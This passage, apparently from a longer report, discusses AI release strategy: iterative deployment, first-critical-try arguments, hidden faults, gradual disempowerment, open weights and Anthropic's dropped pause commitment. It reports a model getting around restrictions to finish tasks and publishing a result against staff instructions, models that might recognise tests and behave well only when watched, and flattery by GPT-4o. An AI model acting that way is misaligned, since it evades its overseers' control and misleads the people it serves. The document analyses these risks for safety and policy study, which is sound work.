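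The case for the bill is that many regulations assume a human will do the work. A rule that requires a signature on every page, for instance, may protect nobody when software fills in the form. Changing a federal rule can take years, and a small company can't afford to wait or lobby. A temporary waiver would let the company show that people are just as safe without the rule, and Congress could use the evidence to decide whether to keep the rule.

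The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, opposes the bill, and some of the bill's terms are hard to defend for an experiment. The White House office could overrule an agency that had refused a waiver, so the people who know most about a danger might not make the final decision. Companies with political connections would have an advantage. Ten years is also ten times as long as the longest real-world test that the EU's 2024 rules allow. By then millions of people might depend on the product, and restoring the rule could be almost impossible.

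The bill's supporters could fix much of this while keeping waivers. They could cap the number of people each waiver affects, give the responsible agency a veto where health or income is at stake, and make each renewal depend on published evidence about harm. These limits would bring the bill closer to a safe-to-fail probe. Without them, a waiver could easily become the first stage of deregulation, tested on the public.

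### Learning how people respond

Regulators and firms have so far learned from sandboxes mostly how rules apply to new products, such as when a note-taking tool counts as a medical device. They have learned much less about how people adapt, partly because of how sandboxes are designed. Ahern notes that sandboxes suit products nearly ready for sale, when a firm's most urgent question is usually whether it may sell them. Firms also want confidentiality and a quick exit, but habits take months to form and are easiest to study in the open.

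The Airlock's one finding about behaviour was that users weren't trying to trick TORTUS. The programme's warning that people will check drafts less carefully over time rests largely on what experts said in workshops. The experts are probably right, but nobody in the programme followed the same doctors for a year to see how fast their attention faded or what would restore it.

A benefits office could use a sandbox to settle the legal questions first, then run its own probes to study caseworkers and claimants. It could also ask the regulator to include a year of follow-up in the plan, with regular figures on how long caseworkers spend on each draft. If review time fell, caseworkers might have become more efficient or might have stopped reading the drafts. Planting errors in the drafts, as in the draft-first probe, would help the office tell which had happened.

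## Releasing frontier models when some failures cannot be undone

If the benefits assistant goes wrong, the city can usually return to its old procedure, but the company that built the underlying model may not have that option. Hundreds of millions of people may use the model, some will try to do harm with it, and a few kinds of failure could be too large or too widespread to reverse. This is a particular problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because nobody has yet seen what people do with a model that capable. OpenAI defends iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model and applies what it learns from the model's use to a more capable successor.

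### How OpenAI came to favour gradual release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI published the full version in November. Other groups had already released larger models by then, but OpenAI completed its planned releases as a test case for other developers.

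Unlike with a canary release, OpenAI could cancel the next stage of GPT-2's release but couldn't withdraw earlier ones, because it had published the model's weights. From 2020, it let developers use its new models through an interface on its own computers, where it could watch for abuse and cut people off. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had insights into misuse that "we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment".

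OpenAI also argues that society needs practice with AI on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work a person can. The company considers a gradual transition better than a sudden one because people would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) combines these reasons. If AI became dangerous in one sudden leap, developers could only practise for that moment, and it would make sense to treat today's models with more caution than their abilities warrant. The company describes its initial refusal to release GPT-2 this way. It now expects continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

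Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement inclined OpenAI to release a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He seems right about the history, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and studied the effects, much as it recommends now. His complaint about the burden of proof is harder to judge, because OpenAI also says in the statement that it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed.

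### What has to be true for this to work

The case for iterative deployment depends on three conditions:

- Small failures of each dangerous kind happen before large ones.
- People can see the small failures and understand what they mean.
- Developers can correct the cause before a large failure happens.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which all three held. A few staff were using a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods. It sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, behavior that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,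 and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor.

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. The replay is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because it covered failures the company already knew about, and the company judged their severity itself.

### A failure with no second try

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of the research institute MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. Nobody would survive a failure to learn from it, so it resembles the gambler's ruin that Taleb and colleagues describe.

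Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will still apply to a much stronger one. Observing a system that can't overpower its operators doesn't show whether it would if it could, just as watching a clerk handle petty cash in front of a camera doesn't show whether he would steal a million pounds. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to.

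A clean record with weaker models is therefore worth only as much as the chance that the fault would have appeared in them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its training method produces a dangerous tendency, and that the tendency would show itself in today's models 30% of the time. If today's models show nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

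If the tendency would have shown itself 90% of the time, the same clean record would reduce the probability to 9%. Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Yudkowsky is about which of these figures is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's long-running model somewhat supports the more hopeful view. It got around restrictions before it could do serious damage, and in one case it wrote openly that it was doing so. A more capable model might not be so open. Developers can also try to provoke dangerous behaviour early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee every important problem, produce it in the right form and find a solution that still works when the danger is real. He is clearly right that this would be hard, but partial success could help.

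He goes much further and considers disaster close to certain with present techniques. The argument about first tries doesn't establish this by itself, because a first try can succeed. Reactor engineers didn't dare to break a whole reactor, so they also had to predict its behavior from tests of its parts. But an AI system, unlike a faulty pump, might behave differently when it is being watched.

### Faults that nobody sees

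Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, focuses on whether people would notice the small failures. One of his examples is a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and the customers' experience slowly gets worse while the executive's figures improve.

He thinks training a model on people's ratings has the same weakness. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its reviewers can recognise 80 of them. Training removes 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The reviewers now see only four faults, so they believe the model has improved by 95%. The model is better, but 24 faults remain, and the reviewers get no warning of the 20 they can't recognise.

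The 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, partly fits this description. OpenAI's A/B test missed the fault because users rated the update favorably, but some people did notice it.

In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, gets a design that works and publishes it. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb, and no number of working generators would prompt them to. Leaded petrol was a slower version of the problem. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could not have revealed the harm it did to people over decades.

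Trial and error also needs a measure of success. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that it's easy to test ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but much harder to test whether Bob got help deciding whom to vote for. Similarly, officials in a benefits office can easily count how many claimants accept a decision, but they will find it harder to learn how many understood it well enough to know whether to appeal.

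Wentworth concludes that researchers should mostly study situations where iteration fails, because humanity probably survives the others anyway. That conclusion seems too quick, because whether iteration works depends partly on how much effort people put into it. If public health officials had measured lead in blood from the start, they might have caught the damage much earlier. There is also a middle case, in which each round of correction works but developers need ten rounds and have time for only four.

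A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, discusses whether developers could start with an AI that usually accepts correction and work carefully towards one that always does. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Harm from reasonable steps

The dangers above involve a failure that people would recognise if they saw it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without such a failure. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote, shop and strike, and because the economy and the state need their work. A government that depends on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and listen to them. If most of its revenue came from AI companies'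 profits, it would have less reason to do either.

This could begin in places like the benefits office. One city replaces half its caseworkers with software, saves money and makes faster decisions. Neighbouring cities come under pressure to do the same. Colleges then stop training caseworkers because the jobs are disappearing, which makes it more expensive for any city to go back. Kulveit and colleagues call this cut in training anticipatory disinvestment, and point out that it can start before the software is good enough to do the work. If the same thing happened in most occupations, people would have less money to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence politics, which would make the change harder to reverse.

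In Kulveit and colleagues' account, small losses come before large ones, but nobody has a reason to call them failures. Total output might rise throughout. By the time people wanted to correct the problem, they would have less power to do so. OpenAI says that gradual release protects people by giving society time to adapt, but in this account adaptation causes the harm, because firms, colleges and governments adapt by relying less on people.

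One reason for some reassurance is that workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century, despite enormous changes in technology, according to figures the paper cites. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to other work, whereas AI may come to do nearly all mental work better than people. Whether it does depends on how far AI continues to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

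The permanent loss of control at the end of the argument remains speculative, since Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and have no estimate of how likely it is. The early steps are easier to believe and can be measured. They also show a weakness in stop rules that compare each step with the one before. Suppose every expansion of AI cuts the number of people who can still do the work by 3%, and officials have agreed to stop if any expansion cuts it by more than 5%. The rule never applies, but after 20 expansions

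0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

of the original number remain. If the rule were instead to stop once the total had fallen 20% below its starting point, it would apply at the eighth expansion. A fixed starting point would not solve the political problem, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for that. It would at least make the loss visible while people could still act on it.

### What a company learns by waiting

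A fail-safe model is not an available alternative to iterative deployment, because nobody knows how to build the world model that guaranteed safe AI would need for a general-purpose system. Developers can't offer lesser guarantees either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company expects to keep the risk of sabotage by its models under control but "cannot make guarantees", partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

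A company also learns little about how people would use a model by withholding it, because laboratory tests can't reproduce its use by millions of students, fraudsters and lonely people. If the company waits a year and then releases the model to everybody at once, the public may be no better prepared than before.

Waiting does help with studies that take a long time. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that released models more slowly could get the answer about one model before deciding about the next. It would learn little about society's response by waiting, but it could learn a good deal about dangers that experts study under controlled conditions, and for biological weapons a controlled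 study is plainly the better way to learn.

### From internal use to public weights

Companies have several choices between locking a model away and giving it to everyone. The table compares them by what the developer could reverse.

| Form of release | What the developer can learn | What it can reverse | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work, under close observation | All access, within minutes | Anything the model has sent outside, or its influence on later models |
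| Vetted partners | How experts use it on their own systems | A partner's access | What partners have learned, copied or leaked |
| Monitored interface | How the public uses and misuses it | Access for one user or everyone; it can also add safeguards | Harm already done, and habits people have formed |
| Public weights | What outsiders decide to report | Only its own future releases | Every copy, including altered ones |

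Internal use exposes the fewest people, but it isn't always the safest stage. OpenAI's long-running model once published a result on a public website after staff had told it to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but others had already copied the method. No great harm followed, because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model. A test is safe to fail only if its effects stay contained, and a 2026 UK government test with live internet access also affected a real software project.

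Anthropic warns in its policy that an AI system widely used inside an AI company might manipulate the training of later systems or the evidence used to judge their safety. Such a deployment has few users, so an exposure cap that counts users would barely limit it. Developers also need to limit which systems the model can reach and how much of their own research depends on it.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to selected users. The same skill helps people who repair software and people who attack it, so early access gave some defenders a head start. A restricted release can't show how the general public would misuse a model. It also favours organisations that the developer knows, and may not make a small charity's website any safer. The head start lasts only until another developer releases a similar model. OpenAI's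 suggestion of releasing what an AI has produced could help more people, since a developer can publish a repair without releasing the model that found the weakness to everyone.

### Why published weights have no rollback

When people use a model through an interface, the file that holds its weights stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the file, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Those users can remove the model's safeguards with further training and ignore any corrections the developer releases later.

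Asking people to delete their copies would hardly help. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the file and each has a 99.9% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%,

or about one in 22,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more.

A developer could try to remove a danger before release, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the model's training data. One of Yudkowsky's claims suggests this would only partly work. He argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. Similarly, a model that is good at programming will probably be fairly good at breaking into programs, even if it was never taught to. Leaving the material out might still make the model less useful to attackers, but someone with the weights could add it back through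 further training. OpenAI's 2025 statement recommends that anyone who shares weights first consider how a malicious person could modify the model, which seems like a minimum precaution.

Open weights also have advantages. Independent researchers can study the model, and OpenAI published GPT-2's weights partly to help people detect text that the model had written. Although the developer can't reverse the release, it may give users more control, and it could even make rollback easier for the benefits office. The city could run the model on its own computers, keep claimants' data there and return to an old version whenever it liked, whereas a vendor can retire a model that the city depends on.

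That is a good reason to publish the weights of models whose worst failures are tolerable. Publishing more dangerous models requires much stronger evidence beforehand. Gans's model of AI adoption also supports taking less risk when nobody can withdraw the technology. Developers who first test a model through a monitored interface can look for misuse while they can still respond to it, but they should also test versions with the safeguards removed.

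### The promise to pause

Probes need stop rules, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had something like one for frontier models. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have matching safeguards ready. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

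Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's assessment, the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks, but the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than it hoped. And some of the safeguards that later models might need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, could be impossible for one company to achieve.

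In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave the company an incentive to say it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause. They also point out that the promise was always conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

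Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. It makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. In other cases, the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing.

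The company's reason is that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the pace to the careless ones. One executive, quoted by Semafor, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

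1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8%. Stopping alone therefore helps, unless the company would have cut each competitor's risk from 2% to below about 1.5% by continuing.

Anthropic's chief executive believes the company has this kind of influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the competitors' models became a quarter less dangerous. Amodei also concedes that a company at the front of the field accelerates it, which could raise everyone's risk.

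Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was serious, but a report that admits a high risk and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect. Other companies may also weaken their own promises. They add that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

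Williams and Freund still viewed the new policy fairly favourably. It requires public risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. That preference is reasonable, but admitting that there is no stop rule is no substitute for having one. City officials who admitted that they would never end a pilot would not make its claimants any safer by saying so.

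### A delay without a trigger

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

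The delay shows that a leading company can slow down without being forced to. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. But the delay isn't a stop rule, because the company had not announced in advance what would trigger or end a delay. The people who decide whether the model is ready also run the company that will sell it.

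Amodei wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. He proposes that governments be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally, and that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. He also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. But he considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

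In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the evaluators and the power to block models, but thinks the delays are far too short. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime. The 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

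Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small may take many years and the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing that lead. The plan gives more weight to the danger of a first critical failure than Amodei's does, but it depends on an international agreement that may not be achievable.

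Lifland nevertheless thinks the 14-day experiment has some value as practice. Anthropic could find out which teams try to avoid the wait, whether anyone can check that the new model is idle, and how much research stops without it. A company that can't keep to a two-week limit it set for itself is unlikely to manage a longer one when a competitor is about to overtake it.
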